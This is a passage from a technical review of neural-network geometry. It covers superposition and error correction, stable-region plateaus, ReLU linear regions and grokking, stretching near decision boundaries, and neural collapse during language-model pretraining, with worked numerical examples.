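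The small effect is probably real, because the contrastive result is based on 318 pairs of directions and the curves fit well, with median residuals of no more than 2%. It also held for contrastive directions in five other models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters, one each from the Llama 3.1, Qwen3, Yi 1.5, Mistral and Aya Expanse families. The mean exponent stayed between 2.24 and 2.63 across these models and several changes to the method, such as perturbing at layer 20, halving or doubling the threshold, and using KL divergence.

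Sensitivity alone would not have shown this. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim measured sensitivity by KL divergence, it varied by a factor of up to about 70 between directions, so they scale each axis by its own breaking angle. Lee and Heimersheim had earlier found that autoencoder directions in GPT-2 could have more or less effect than their baseline, depending on the type of autoencoder and how many latents were active.

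Averaged random differences are an imperfect match for contrastive directions. A contrastive direction leads from one group of real activations to another. Each random difference also connects two real activations, but averaging 30 unrelated differences gives a direction that no longer connects particular activations and is close to a random direction with realistic covariance. Single differences between unrelated activations would test whether connecting two real activations is enough to raise the exponent.

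### Rotated directions and a network with known features

If p reflects how well a direction matches a feature, it should fall as the direction turns away from that feature. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim rotated 40 pairs of contrastive directions in steps towards random ones, the median exponent fell steadily from about 2.4 to 2.0. The fitting procedure therefore doesn't give values above 2 for every pair, but this result doesn't establish that the original directions were features.

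They therefore repeated the test on a small network with known features. Its input has two coordinates equal to 1 and the rest equal to 0, plus random noise that the network has to remove. The network has 1,024 hidden units for 4,096, 8,192 or 16,384 features. Each unit applies tanh³, which strongly suppresses small values. An input of 1 gives about 0.44, but 0.3 gives only about 0.025.

The exponent p was between 3 and 3.4 for the true feature directions. In one network with 8,192 features, the output left its plateau after a move of 4.1 to 4.3 along a feature, 4.7 along an even mixture and 5.9 along a random direction. When the directions tested had a cosine similarity of about 0.8 with the true features, p fell to between 2.3 and 2.6. The exponent of 2.3 in language models could therefore come from imperfect estimates of features whose true exponent is 3 or more, or it could equally be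 the true value.

The small network shows that the method detects error correction where it exists. The network gives no evidence that training produces such correction, because its designers chose an activation function that suppresses noise, fixed the main weights at random values and tuned only a few settings.

A high exponent also doesn't prove that a direction is a feature. In preliminary experiments whose data they did not publish, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim searched for directions with the largest p and found some that did not otherwise behave like features. They tentatively concluded that an exponent above 2 is necessary but not sufficient for a feature.

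### Other reasons for plateaus

Lawrence Chan, who co-wrote the paper by Hänni and colleagues, doubted that plateaus are informative about superposition. In a comment on Heimersheim's 2024 post, he argued that a model that predicts well should be consistent around realistic activations but may behave oddly elsewhere. He also assumed that the model reads information along particular directions, so random perturbations have little effect because they are nearly perpendicular to all of them. Neither assumption involves superposition, so he regarded the experiments mainly as a check that the measuring techniques work.

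Heimersheim agreed that the results can't show whether a model uses superposition. He had assumed that it does and was looking for error correction. He thought a model that predicts well most likely becomes insensitive to small changes because its later layers shrink perturbations to realistic activations. This might happen because ReLU units stay off until their input passes a threshold. Some form of error correction would then still be needed, but not necessarily the kind that the superposition theory describes.

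The disagreement depends partly on how broadly one defines error correction. In the broad sense, it is any process by which later layers suppress small disturbances, and a plateau in the late layers is direct evidence of it. In the narrow sense, it is a response to interference between features. A plateau gives little support to the narrow claim, because good prediction, noise from other sources and interference would all make a plateau more likely.

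A reader commenting on LASR Labs' post about its paper by Janiak and colleagues suggested that attention layers add noise because they pass on limited information, and that the MLP blocks then remove this noise. For example, two prompts that both lead to "Albert Einstein", one about a German physicist with wacky hair and one about general relativity, might arrive in different parts of a basin and then converge.

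The 2026 exponents are harder to derive from Chan's two assumptions. If the later layers responded only linearly, the squared distance between outputs would be a quadratic form and p would be exactly 2. The measured values require a nonlinear response that favours particular directions. Good prediction is compatible with such a response but doesn't imply it.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also mention the possibility that realistic activations lie on a low-dimensional curved surface and later layers pull nearby points back to it. If contrastive directions run along this surface and mixtures leave it, the model would resist mixtures more than single directions, and p would exceed 2 without any threshold for individual features. The wealth and gender pair is slight evidence against this. Texts about poor women are common, so the mixture should stay close to realistic activations, yet p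 for this pair was 2.40. A proper test would compare feature pairs that often occur together with pairs that almost never do. If the surface is responsible, p should be closer to 2 for the common pairs.

### What the theory implies for training

No one appears to have measured the exponent at successive checkpoints, so this account of training is inference. Hänni and colleagues prove that a sufficiently wide MLP layer with random weights makes the pairwise combinations of its input features linearly readable, so a network can do part of what the theory requires before any training. But a correction layer needs input weights that match the directions in which earlier layers store their features, and random weights would not match them. Computation in superposition could therefore begin before correction does.

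Width is fixed within a training run, so interference grows if the model learns to represent more features at once. The need for error correction would grow with it, which agrees with the sharpening that Janiak and colleagues saw in the OLMo models. Chan's account also implies sharpening, since a model that predicts better should be more consistent around realistic activations.

A commenter on the LASR Labs post distinguishes two changes during training. Outputs within a region become more alike, which the commenter attributes to the model correcting interference or other noise. Regions also split, which the commenter attributes to the model making finer distinctions between prompts. The error-correction theory predicts only the first change, because even a model without superposition would need new boundaries as it learned to tell more prompts apart.

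Measuring p and the plateaus at the same checkpoints would help distinguish between the accounts. The curves are nearly straight at initialisation, which implies a nearly linear response, so p should start near 2. If plateaus formed while p stayed near 2, thresholds on individual features could not be the cause. If p and the plateaus changed together, that would support the narrow theory. The experimenter would have to recompute the contrastive directions at each checkpoint, because the features move during training.

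### What the theory implies for model size

Features interfere less in wider models. Liu and colleagues trained small networks to store up to 10,240 features in far fewer dimensions. When the networks represented all the features in superposition, the squared overlap between the well-represented ones fell in proportion to 1/width. They also examined the unembedding matrices of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen and Pythia models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, treating each token as a feature. The average squared overlap again fell roughly as 1/width. Doubling the width roughly halves the squared overlap, so a typical overlap shrinks by a factor of about 1.4.

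These measurements are of the model's last matrix, where no plateau can form. Applying them to features inside the network is an inference, although the geometry is the same.

Less interference should reduce the need for correction. Suppose the interference in a reading never exceeds ε. A threshold that turns readings within ε of 0 into 0 and readings within ε of 1 into 1 has to rise from 0 to 1 between ε and 1 − ε, so its slope must reach at least 1/(1 − 2ε). For ε = 1/3, this gives a slope of 3, as in the rounding function. The illustrative values in the table assume that 20 features are present in every model and that the threshold has to tolerate three times the typical interference.

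| Model | Width | Typical interference | Smallest slope that removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-0.5B | 896 | 0.15 | 9.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1,536 | 0.11 | 3.2 |
| Qwen2-7B | 3,584 | 0.07 | 1.8 |
| OLMo-1B | 2,048 | 0.10 | 2.5 |
| OLMo-7B | 4,096 | 0.07 | 1.7 |

On these assumptions, wider models could work with softer boundaries, but Janiak and colleagues found sharper ones in the larger models. Depth could reverse the prediction. A deeper model has more layers in which errors can grow and more chances to correct them, and repeated correction sharpens the boundaries. Applying the rounding function twice gives a slope of 9 in the middle, and applying it three times gives 27. But depth can't explain the difference between Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B, which have the same number of layers.

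Larger models might also have more features present at once. Interference depends on the ratio of that number to the width, so Qwen2-7B would have more interference than Qwen2-1.5B only if it had more than 2.3 times as many features present. The total number of stored features matters much less. According to Li and colleagues' derivation, a layer that computes all pairwise combinations needs a width that grows in proportion to the number of features present but, when that number is small enough, only with the logarithm of the number stored. Going from 20,000 stored features to 200,000 would increase the necessary width by about 23%. Counting the active latents in a sparse autoencoder can't establish how many features are present, because the count depends on how strongly the autoencoder's training penalises active latents.

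A larger model may correct errors more thoroughly because it has more capacity to do so, even if it has less need to. Qwen2-7B has more than twice as many MLP units per layer as Qwen2-1.5B, and the corrections in the proof by Hänni and colleagues become more accurate with width. But if greater need and greater capacity can each sharpen a boundary, the theory fits almost any trend in model size, so the sharper boundaries in larger models are poor evidence for it.

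Varying how crowded the features are would test this explanation better than varying model size. In the small network with known features, p was highest when there were 16 features per unit. In the networks of Liu and colleagues, stronger weight decay, which shrinks the weights more at each training step, left only the most frequent features represented, with little overlap. An experimenter could try to use weight decay to vary superposition in small transformers of equal width and depth. If interference causes the plateaus, they should weaken as the overlap between features falls, provided the models still predict equally well.

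## Linear regions and local stretching during training

In a ReLU network with a few hundred units, researchers can map every polytope in a two-dimensional slice of the input space and repeat this during training. They have not yet counted the stable regions of a language model. Most of the mapping experiments use image classifiers, where the closest counterpart to a stable-region boundary is the decision boundary, the surface where the predicted class changes.

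### The polytopes of a two-unit network

Consider a network with inputs x and y, two ReLU units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x − y)

h₂ = max(0, x + y − 2)

f = 2h₁ − h₂

The first unit is on where x is greater than y, and the second is on where x + y is greater than 2. The lines x = y and x + y = 2 cross at (1, 1) and divide the plane into four polytopes. We can find the function in each polytope by writing out the units that are on and replacing the others with zero.

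| h₁ | h₂ | Where | Output f |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | x < y and x + y < 2 | 0 |
| On | Off | x > y and x + y < 2 | 2x − 2y |
| Off | On | x < y and x + y > 2 | −x − y + 2 |
| On | On | x > y and x + y > 2 | x − 3y + 2 |

The output's slope changes abruptly at the boundary between two polytopes, though the output itself is continuous. If x rises by 0.01, the output rises by 0.01 where both units are on and falls by 0.01 where only h₂ is on.

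Units in a second layer have bent boundaries. Suppose a third unit computes h₃ = max(0, h₁ + h₂ − 1). Where both h₁ and h₂ are on, h₁ + h₂ equals 2x − 2, so the third unit switches along x = 1.5. Where only h₁ is on, it switches along x − y = 1, and where only h₂ is on, it switches along x + y = 3. Where both are off, it never switches. The three pieces join into one bent line, which cuts three of the four polytopes in two and brings the total to seven.

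A third unit in the first layer would also give at most seven. In general, m units in a single layer divide a space of n dimensions into at most

C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, n)

polytopes, where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i units out of m. For three units and two dimensions, this is 1 + 3 + 3 = 7. When m is much larger than n, the sum is close to mⁿ/n!.

### How many polytopes networks have in practice

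Depth allows far larger numbers in principle, because each layer can fold the output of the layer before. Take a network with one input between 0 and 1, in which every layer uses two units to compute

t(x) = 2·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1/2).

The output of one layer rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0. With a second identical layer, it rises and falls twice. Ten layers, with 20 units in total, produce a graph with 512 peaks and 1,024 straight pieces, while a single layer of 20 units could produce at most 21 pieces.

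Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, showed that ordinary networks come nowhere near the maximum. For a network with N units in total and n inputs, they proved that the average number of polytopes per unit of volume is at most

(TN)ⁿ/n!

where T depends on how steeply the units respond to the input and how tightly their thresholds are bunched. In wide networks with standard random weights, depth makes little difference to T, so a deep network should start with about as many polytopes as a shallow one with the same number of units.

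This is because a unit makes many walls along a line only if its input crosses its threshold many times, which requires either very large swings or smaller swings placed exactly around the threshold. The folding network uses exact placement. If we halve the two output weights in each layer to 1 and 2, the first layer's output never exceeds 1/2, so later layers never fold it and the number of pieces falls from 1,024 to two.

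Training does not seem to produce such arrangements either. Hanin and Rolnick trained small networks on the MNIST handwritten digits and counted the polytopes in planes through the origin and two training images. The count started near N²/2, which is 1,800 for three layers of 20 units. Over 20 passes through the data, it fell slightly and then recovered.

Further experiments used tasks that favour a large number of polytopes. Networks with 96 units had to memorise random labels for random points in a plane, which requires a function that rises and falls many times. The expected number of polytopes at initialisation was 96²/2 = 4,608. The number rose with the amount of memorisation, but only by a small factor, and when the task became too hard the network failed to learn at all.

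The theorem alone allows the number of polytopes to grow during training, because training could make the units steeper and so raise T. The evidence that the number stays roughly constant comes from experiments on small, fully connected networks. If this holds more widely, networks develop their structure by rearranging existing polytopes or changing how much the output's slope differs between them, rather than by adding many more.

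### Grokking and the movement of the walls

In *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024) tracked where the boundaries between linear regions move during training. They wanted to explain grokking, in which a network becomes accurate on new examples long after it has learned its training examples almost perfectly. Power and colleagues had described grokking in 2022 in small transformers learning modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders).

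Humayun and colleagues found a similar delay for adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make the classifier fail. They trained ResNet18, an 18-layer image network, on the small photographs in the CIFAR10 dataset. The network began to resist adversarial changes only after about 10,000 training steps. After 200,000 steps it was almost as accurate on the altered test images as on the originals.

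One measure, called local complexity, uses 50 points around an input, found by taking a short step forwards and backwards along each of 25 random perpendicular directions. It counts the network's units that are on for some of these points and off for others. The boundary of each such unit passes through the neighbourhood of the input.

We can do the same in the two-unit network with steps of 0.2 along the x and y axes. Around (1.5, 1.4), h₁ is off at (1.3, 1.4) and on at (1.7, 1.4), while h₂ is on at all four surrounding points, so the local complexity is 1. Around (1.5, 1.0), both units are on at all four points, so the local complexity is 0.

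This method counts the boundaries between linear regions, which takes much less computation than counting the regions. It becomes less reliable in deep networks because the layers distort the neighbourhood, so the experimenters kept the steps very short, usually 0.005. They also compared it with an exact calculation in a small MNIST network at 20 checkpoints, and the two numbers rose and fell together.

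Local complexity around the training images typically went through three phases. It fell at first, except in networks with unusually large initial weights. It then rose, generally until the network fitted its training data. The final phase was a second fall, which always began before the delayed improvement in accuracy or robustness.

The second fall also occurred around test images and random points. Exact maps of planes through three training images showed that the walls had gathered along the decision boundary. In one network late in training, the density of polytopes was roughly three times as high beside the decision boundary as further away. Two windows beside the boundary contained 123,156 and 88,362 polytopes, while two windows of the same area further away contained 33,273 and 32,018. These counts come from only four windows in one network, whose initial weights were eight times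 the usual size, but the maps of other networks show the same concentration.

Hanin and Rolnick's nearly constant polytope counts are compatible with this, since walls can move without changing the number of polytopes. The two studies may also describe different stages of training. With batches of 128 images and all 60,000 MNIST training images, 20 passes take about 9,400 steps. In Humayun and colleagues' MNIST network, which trained on only 1,000 images, the second fall began around step 10,000. The slight drop and recovery that Hanin and Rolnick saw could therefore be the first two phases.

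### What causes the delayed robustness

Humayun and colleagues conclude that the movement of the boundaries between linear regions causes grokking. The timing fits, but a network can still be sensitive to small changes in an input that has no region boundaries nearby. The function f(x) = 100x has no region boundaries, yet changing x by 0.01 changes its output by 1. To resist adversarial changes, a network needs a small slope around the image as well as distance from the decision boundary. The second fall in local complexity may accompany a flattening of the function without causing the robustness.

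Adding batch normalisation comes closer to an intervention on the walls, because it places them close to the training data. The technique shifts and rescales each unit's input using its mean and spread over a batch of examples. In the CIFAR10 networks, adding it made the delayed robustness disappear or come much later. In a ResNet18 trained with it on the full ImageNet collection, local complexity kept rising throughout training. These results contradict the "always" in the paper's title. They support a link between walls and robustness, but batch normalisation also changes much else about training.

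Wider and deeper networks trained on MNIST entered the final phase sooner, while random labels delayed it. More weight decay sometimes hastened it and sometimes delayed it. Humayun and colleagues had no theory of why the boundaries between linear regions first gather around the data and later move away.

Patel and Montúfar (2024), in *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, supply part of one. They define local complexity as the average amount of wall per unit of volume around the data, after adding a little random noise to each unit's threshold. If zᵢ(x) is the input to unit i and ρᵢ is the probability density of its noisy threshold, the result is approximately the sum over units of the average of

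‖∇zᵢ(x)‖ · ρᵢ(zᵢ(x))

counting only units that can affect the output at x. The formula is easiest to follow in one dimension. If zᵢ rises with a slope of 3, it covers a range of 0.03 while x moves by 0.01. If the threshold has a probability density of 2 there, the chance that it lies in this range is 0.03 × 2 = 0.06. Dividing by 0.01 gives 6 walls per unit of x, which is the slope times the density.

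Patel and Montúfar then trained a four-layer network on 1,000 MNIST images and saw the same late fall in local complexity, along with rising robustness. This reproduces the original finding, though in a very similar set-up. They also cite Cohan and colleagues (2022), who found that as reinforcement-learning agents trained, polytopes became less dense along the paths the agents took.

In Patel and Montúfar's theory, the average steepness of the output around the data is at most a constant times C times the local complexity, ignoring small correction terms. C is the largest factor by which any later part of the network can stretch a distance. Having fewer boundaries between linear regions near the data therefore lowers the upper limit on steepness, provided that C does not grow. But a sharper decision boundary can make C grow. If the local complexity halves while C triples, the limit rises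 by half. Patel and Montúfar found that C can complicate the relationship in practice.

They also show that small weights limit local complexity, and their networks with stronger weight decay usually had lower local complexity. This can't be the whole explanation for the late fall, since Humayun and colleagues saw one in CIFAR10 networks they trained without weight decay. The training dynamics have not yet been fully explained.

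### Stretching near decision boundaries

Walls mark where the slope changes, but not how steep the function is on either side. Zavatone-Veth, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Neural networks learn to magnify areas near decision boundaries*, measured the stretching itself. They published a later version as *How does training shape the Riemannian geometry of neural network representations?* (2026). If J is the Jacobian of a hidden layer's activation with respect to the input, their measure is the volume element

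√det(JᵀJ)

which gives the factor by which the network magnifies a tiny area or volume around the input. For the Jacobian with rows (3, 0) and (1, 1), JᵀJ has the rows (10, 1) and (1, 1). Its determinant is 9, so the network triples the area of a small square.

The volume element combines all directions into one number. A Jacobian with rows (10, 0) and (0, 0.1) has a volume element of 1, even though it stretches one direction tenfold. A path through activation space could therefore cross a strongly stretched strip where the volume element has an ordinary value.

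Before training, the stretching has no connection with the task in a very wide network. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues proved this for a hidden layer with infinitely many units φ(w·x + b), where the weights w and biases b are random draws from normal distributions and φ is smooth. In suitable units, JᵀJ is then the average of

φ′(w·x + b)² wwᵀ

over all possible weights and biases. If we rotate the input x and every weight vector w together, each product w·x stays the same. The rotated weights are also exactly as probable as the original ones. The volume element must therefore be equal at all inputs that are the same distance from the origin, whichever classes they belong to.

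Training breaks this symmetry. In the simplest experiment, small networks learned to separate points above a wave-shaped curve from points below it. Before training, the peaks in the volume element had no clear relation to the curve, but by the end of training they lay close to it. The match was rough with 5 hidden units and clear with 250.

A network with one hidden layer did the same for MNIST digits. Zavatone-Veth and colleagues blended an image of a 7 into an image of a 6, pixel by pixel, and calculated the volume element along this path. During training, the volume element grew in the middle of the path, near the decision boundary, and stayed relatively small at the two real images. This resembles the interpolation between two prompts, except that the blending happens in the input and the measurement in a hidden layer.

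The hidden layer matters because a classifier's output more or less has to change quickly at a decision boundary, but its hidden activations need not, since the last layer could separate the classes. In ResNet-34, a deeper image network, the contrast between stretched and unstretched inputs grew from the first of its four blocks to the last. This agrees with the layer-by-layer sharpening of plateaus in GPT-2 Large, although the measurement for each block runs from the pixels to the end of that block and so accumulates with depth.

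ResNet-34 also stretched the space around misplaced decision boundaries, but not in slices between three correctly classified images of the same class. The stretching thus follows the distinctions the network makes, whether or not they are correct.

Zavatone-Veth and colleagues tested two methods that train image networks without class labels, adding a simple classifier after training to define the decision boundaries. Networks trained with Barlow Twins showed the stretching, but those trained with SimCLR showed no clear pattern. The researchers suggest that Euclidean geometry may be the wrong way to measure SimCLR's activations because the method normalises them to a fixed length.

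The smooth theory does not cover ReLU networks, because their Jacobian is constant within each polytope and changes abruptly at the boundaries. Even so, a ResNet-34 with ReLU showed much the same stretching as one with GELU. The evidence is also limited because nearly all of it comes from two-dimensional tasks or from lines and planes through image space, and a half-blended digit is not a realistic image. In a partial check, ambiguous digits from an image generator had larger volume elements on average than clean test digits. It is unknown whether the stretching improves accuracy on new examples, and it could make a network oversensitive to small changes.

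### Polytopes and stable regions in language models

Janiak and colleagues saw hundreds or thousands of gates change sign across one apparent stable-region boundary in Qwen2-0.5B. That number is not surprising. When Hanin and Rolnick drew lines through the input space of 96-unit networks, each line passed through roughly 96 polytopes, so a typical unit switched about once. The last layer of Qwen2-0.5B has 4,864 gates, and a path through its activation space would be expected to cross many of their boundaries. This does not explain why the output hardly responds to most of these crossings.

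Many walls between polytopes may affect the output as little as those of the eighteen extra units in the drawing of the sheet, and the slope changes at several walls can also cancel out. Training could therefore merge two stable regions or split one without changing the number of polytopes, by changing how strongly a few units influence the output.

The position of the walls is more informative. The experiment that froze the MLP blocks in GPT-2 Large also recorded which MLP units were on at each step of the path between two prompts. The density of walls was measured as the number of units that switched between consecutive steps, divided by the distance that the MLP block's input moved. Dividing by distance is necessary because activations move further per step at a plateau boundary. For example, the density is the same if 40 units switch over a distance of 4 or 10 switch over a distance of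 1.

Even after this correction, the density rose moderately at the plateau boundary and nowhere else on the path. The rise was fairly consistent across layers, and a pair of prompts without plateaus didn't show it. Walls are therefore denser at a stable-region boundary in GPT-2 Large, much as they are at the decision boundaries of image classifiers. This result comes from example prompts in one fully trained model, so it doesn't show whether the walls moved there during training.

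### Why polytopes are only approximate in these models

Neither model uses ReLU. A ReLU unit's slope jumps from 0 to 1 when its input passes zero, but GPT-2 Large uses GELU, whose slope changes gradually. The slope of GELU goes from 0.42 at an input of −0.1 to 0.58 at +0.1, so a unit's input can change sign with little effect on the function. Between inputs of −1 and −0.1, the slope rises from −0.08 to 0.42 even though the input stays negative. Counting sign changes therefore includes some unimportant changes and misses some larger ones.

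Qwen2 would not be linear within a region of fixed gate signs even if its gates used ReLU, because each gate is multiplied by another unit that also varies with the input. If both have the value x, their product is x², whose slope changes continuously even if the gate never switches. Attention and the normalisation steps are not piecewise linear either, so for these models "polytope" is only a label for a pattern of signs.

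### What classifiers can't establish about language models

An image classifier can reach almost zero training error because each training image usually has one correct answer. The late movement of the boundaries between linear regions begins after that point. A language model in pretraining never gets close to zero error, because many words can follow most passages. Yet in OLMo-7B, patches of solid colour separated by visible edges had already appeared at 50 billion tokens. If the same process is at work there, it cannot require near-zero training error.

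An image's pixels stay the same throughout training, so researchers can compare the same inputs at every checkpoint, but the activation after a language model's first layer changes as that layer learns. A decision boundary between ten classes also has no exact equivalent in a model that assigns probabilities to more than 100,000 tokens. Two activations in different stable regions can have the same most probable token, and a small change in two nearly equal probabilities can change which token is most probable.

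Humayun and colleagues trained a 12-layer GPT with GELU MLP units to predict the next character in Shakespeare's works. Local complexity rose, then began to fall before test accuracy peaked, and kept falling while the model became robust to small changes in its token embeddings. They also measured local complexity in a plane through three training points. At step 197 it was high close to the points, but by step 372,759 it was concentrated away from them, especially in the deeper layers.

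Of these experiments, this one comes closest to showing the walls between linear regions move while a language model trains. But the model trained on a small dataset for hundreds of thousands of steps, so it must have seen the same passages many times, whereas large models see most of their text only a few times. The maps also leave out the model's predictions, so they don't show whether the walls gathered where the predicted character changes.

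The public OLMo checkpoints would allow a more direct test. At each checkpoint, an experimenter could measure local complexity at the steepest point of the path between two prompts and at the path's two ends. If the classifier results carry over, the ratio of local complexity at the steepest point to that at the ends should rise as the boundary between the prompts sharpens. If the ratio stayed constant, the sharpening would have to come from larger slope changes at the existing boundaries between linear regions.

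## How activations gather into clusters during training

A sharp change in the output might depend on where training places the activations of real text. If these activations formed tight clusters, the later layers could switch from one response to another in the empty space between clusters. In image classifiers trained for long enough, the activations of each class shrink almost to a point. But in language models, Abrahao (2026), in *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden*, found that activations begin to cluster by category of next token within the first hundred training steps and later largely spread out again.

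### Neural collapse in image classifiers

Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, trained three kinds of image network (VGG, ResNet and DenseNet) on seven datasets, ranging from MNIST digits to ImageNet photographs. Training lasted 300 or 350 epochs, or passes through the data. They observed four changes in the activations just before the class scores, and called them neural collapse:

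- The activations of each class converge on their average, the class mean.
- The class means, measured from the overall average, become equally long and separated by equal angles. With C classes, the cosine between any two means approaches −1/(C − 1), which is the widest separation that all pairs can have at once.
- The weight vector that scores a class comes to point in the same direction as the class mean.
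- The network chooses the class whose mean is nearest to the activation.

With three classes the cosine is −1/2, which gives the arrangement of three directions at 120 degrees from the example of superposition.

Papyan and colleagues measured the shrinking of the classes with

Tr(Σ_W Σ_B†) / C

where Σ_W is the covariance of activations around their class means and Σ_B is the covariance of the class means around the overall average. The symbol † stands for the pseudo-inverse, which inverts a matrix only in the directions where it isn't zero, and Tr adds up the diagonal. If activations have a single coordinate, this is the within-class variance divided by the between-class variance and by the number of classes. The table shows an invented example with four activations in two classes.

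| Checkpoint | Class 1 | Class 2 | Within-class variance | Between-class variance | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | −3 and −1 | 1 and 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.125 |
| Late | −2.1 and −1.9 | 1.9 and 2.1 | 0.01 | 4 | 0.00125 |

The class means stay at −2 and 2, but the measure falls to a hundredth of its early value. When activations have more coordinates, the measure includes only the spread along directions in which the class means differ. Ten class means can differ along at most nine directions, so activations could still vary along all the others when the measure reaches zero.

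Training continues to change the activations after the network classifies every training image correctly, because the loss is still above zero. A correct answer with a probability of 60% has a loss of 0.51, and raising the probability to 99% reduces the loss to 0.01. Papyan and colleagues call this the terminal phase of training, and define it as starting when training accuracy reaches 99.9%, or 99.6% for ImageNet. The activations within each class kept moving closer together well into this phase. From the start of the phase to the last epoch, test accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points over all 21. Most of the gain in resistance to adversarial changes came during this phase.

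The tighter clusters may not have caused these gains. *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that a ResNet18 trained on CIFAR10 did not show the same collapse on test images. In several other settings, more collapse on the training data coincided with worse performance on new data.

### Why language models don't meet the conditions

*Linguistic Collapse* (Wu and Papyan, 2024) describes four ways in which predicting the next token, a classification task with one class per token, differs from image classification. One is the number of classes. Classes can be spaced perfectly evenly only if they outnumber the dimensions by at most one, but Qwen2-0.5B has about 170 times as many tokens as dimensions. Another is that the classes are very unequal in size. In TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, a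 token occurs about 16,000 times on average, with a standard deviation of more than 32,000.

Many contexts also have several valid continuations. More than half of the TinyStories sequences begin with "Once upon a time", and about three quarters of those continue with a comma. Finally, developers usually train language models for only a few epochs, so the models never approach zero training error. But *Wide Neural Networks Trained with Weight Decay Provably Exhibit Neural Collapse* (2024) assumes low training error in its proof that classes shrink to their means.

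Ambiguous contexts rule out complete collapse in a model that predicts well. Suppose a comma follows one context 75% of the time and another 99% of the time. If both activations moved to the mean for commas, the unembedding would give both contexts the same probabilities, so the model must keep the activations apart to predict correctly.

Abrahao proves a related lower limit for a category of two tokens, such as "he" and "she". If q is the average probability of "he" within the category and I is the information that the context provides about the choice, the difference between the two logits must have a variance of at least

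16·q(1 − q)·I

Suppose half of the contexts favour "he" with a probability of 88% and the rest favour "she" equally strongly. Then q is 0.5 and I is about 0.33 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), so the limit is 1.3. The actual variance is about 4, because the difference is about +2 in half of the contexts and −2 in the others. All 286 token pairs that Abrahao tested in four models satisfied the inequality, with a median variance 21 times the limit. The limit therefore rules out complete collapse of such a category but is too loose to predict the spread well.

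Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026) argue in *Structure Before Collapse* that a model able to memorise all its training contexts should collapse, because most long contexts occur only once and so have only one observed continuation. They tested this in small transformers with artificial languages. In the simplest language, 800 inputs such as "768, dark red, small circle" each had one of eight labels, in this case "red circle". Early in training, inputs that shared a colour or a shape had similar activations even if their labels differed. Over 10,000 epochs this similarity faded and the activations became organised by label alone, especially in the larger models. A large language model sees most passages only a few times, so its activations are unlikely to reach that stage.

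### Clustering during the pretraining of larger models

Abrahao tracked clustering across the public checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo-2 by dividing the variance of activations into three parts: the spread among contexts followed by the same token, the spread of token averages within a category, and the spread between categories. The main results use activations from the second-to-last layer and ten categories that a clustering algorithm found in the final checkpoint.

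In Pythia, the category share stayed at about 3% until step 16 and multiplied between steps 32 and 64. It peaked at 15 to 21% within the first thousand steps, then fell to about 6% between steps 4,000 and 32,000. In four of the six model sizes it later recovered by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8. Pythia-6.9B recovered only slightly, and the share in Pythia-1B ended at 4.6%, its lowest level after the peak, for reasons that are unknown. OLMo-2-1B followed a similar course over a much longer run:

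| Training tokens | Category share |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2% |
| About 1 billion | 20.1% |
| 21 billion | 8.3% |
| 1.3 trillion | 12.4% |
| 4 trillion | 10.8% |

Classes in an image classifier become tighter late in training, but here the clearest clusters appear near the beginning. Abrahao's choice of categories probably didn't create this early peak, because they came from the final checkpoint and should fit the final activations best. Parts of speech, which don't depend on the model, produced the same rise, fall and partial recovery. The OLMo-2 result is the more trustworthy of the two, since Abrahao fixed the criteria in advance and checked that every checkpoint had different weights. It met three of the four criteria. Abrahao excluded Pythia-2.8B because an earlier loading error had returned the final model for every checkpoint.

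Another change at the start of pretraining is also called collapse. *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?* (2025) reports that the average cosine similarity between last-layer activations in four Pythia models rose from 0.4–0.65 at initialisation to more than 0.9 within a few steps, so activations for different tokens pointed in nearly the same direction. They can still form clusters. For example, the activations (10, 0.1) and (10, −0.1) have a cosine similarity of 0.9998, but subtracting their average leaves two opposite vectors. The measure that Papyan and colleagues used may miss this kind of collapse. Sakamoto and Sato (2025), in *Explaining Grokking and Information Bottleneck through Neural Collapse Emergence*, point out that the measure does not fall to zero when all activations converge on a single point, because the between-class variance shrinks as well.

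Abrahao compared 14 finished models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and found no consistent effect of size. Spread among contexts with the same next token accounted for 79 to 91% of the variance in every model except GPT-2 XL, where it accounted for 69%. The category share was 9.8% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, 9.9% in the 1.5B model and 7.4% in the 3B model. Janiak and colleagues found sharper boundaries in the larger models of the previous generation, Qwen2. If size also has no consistent effect on clustering in Qwen2, tighter clusters near the output do not explain why its larger models have sharper boundaries.

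### Size and training length in small language models

Wu and Papyan reached a different conclusion about size. They trained transformers on TinyStories in 30 shapes, with 1 to 12 layers, vectors of 64 to 1,024 numbers and 3.4 to 205 million parameters. They trained models of each shape for 1, 3 and 10 epochs and with two strengths of weight decay. The classes were the 29,233 tokens that occur in the stories.

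Because they varied width, depth and training length separately, their results show which properties change with each one. The last column of the table gives the share of the variation in validation loss that each property accounts for (R²) across a further 21 models that differed only in the order of the training data.

| Property | Greater width | Greater depth | More epochs | R² at fixed size |
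|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread within token classes | Falls clearly | Falls somewhat | Falls | 0.19 |
| Even spread of class means over a sphere | Improves | Improves | Improves | 0.49 |
| Alignment of weights with class means | No trend | No trend | Rises | 0.32 |
| Agreement with the nearest-mean rule | Usually rises | Rises | Rises | 0.49 |

The comparison at fixed size suggests that collapse and good prediction are related even when scale and training length are held constant. The evidence is weakest for the spread within classes, whose p-value of 0.0485 would not be significant after correcting for the seven properties tested. All 21 models had only two layers and were trained for only one epoch.

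The fall in spread with width may be partly an effect of the measure. For two classes with means μ₁ and μ₂ and variances σ₁² and σ₂², Wu and Papyan calculated

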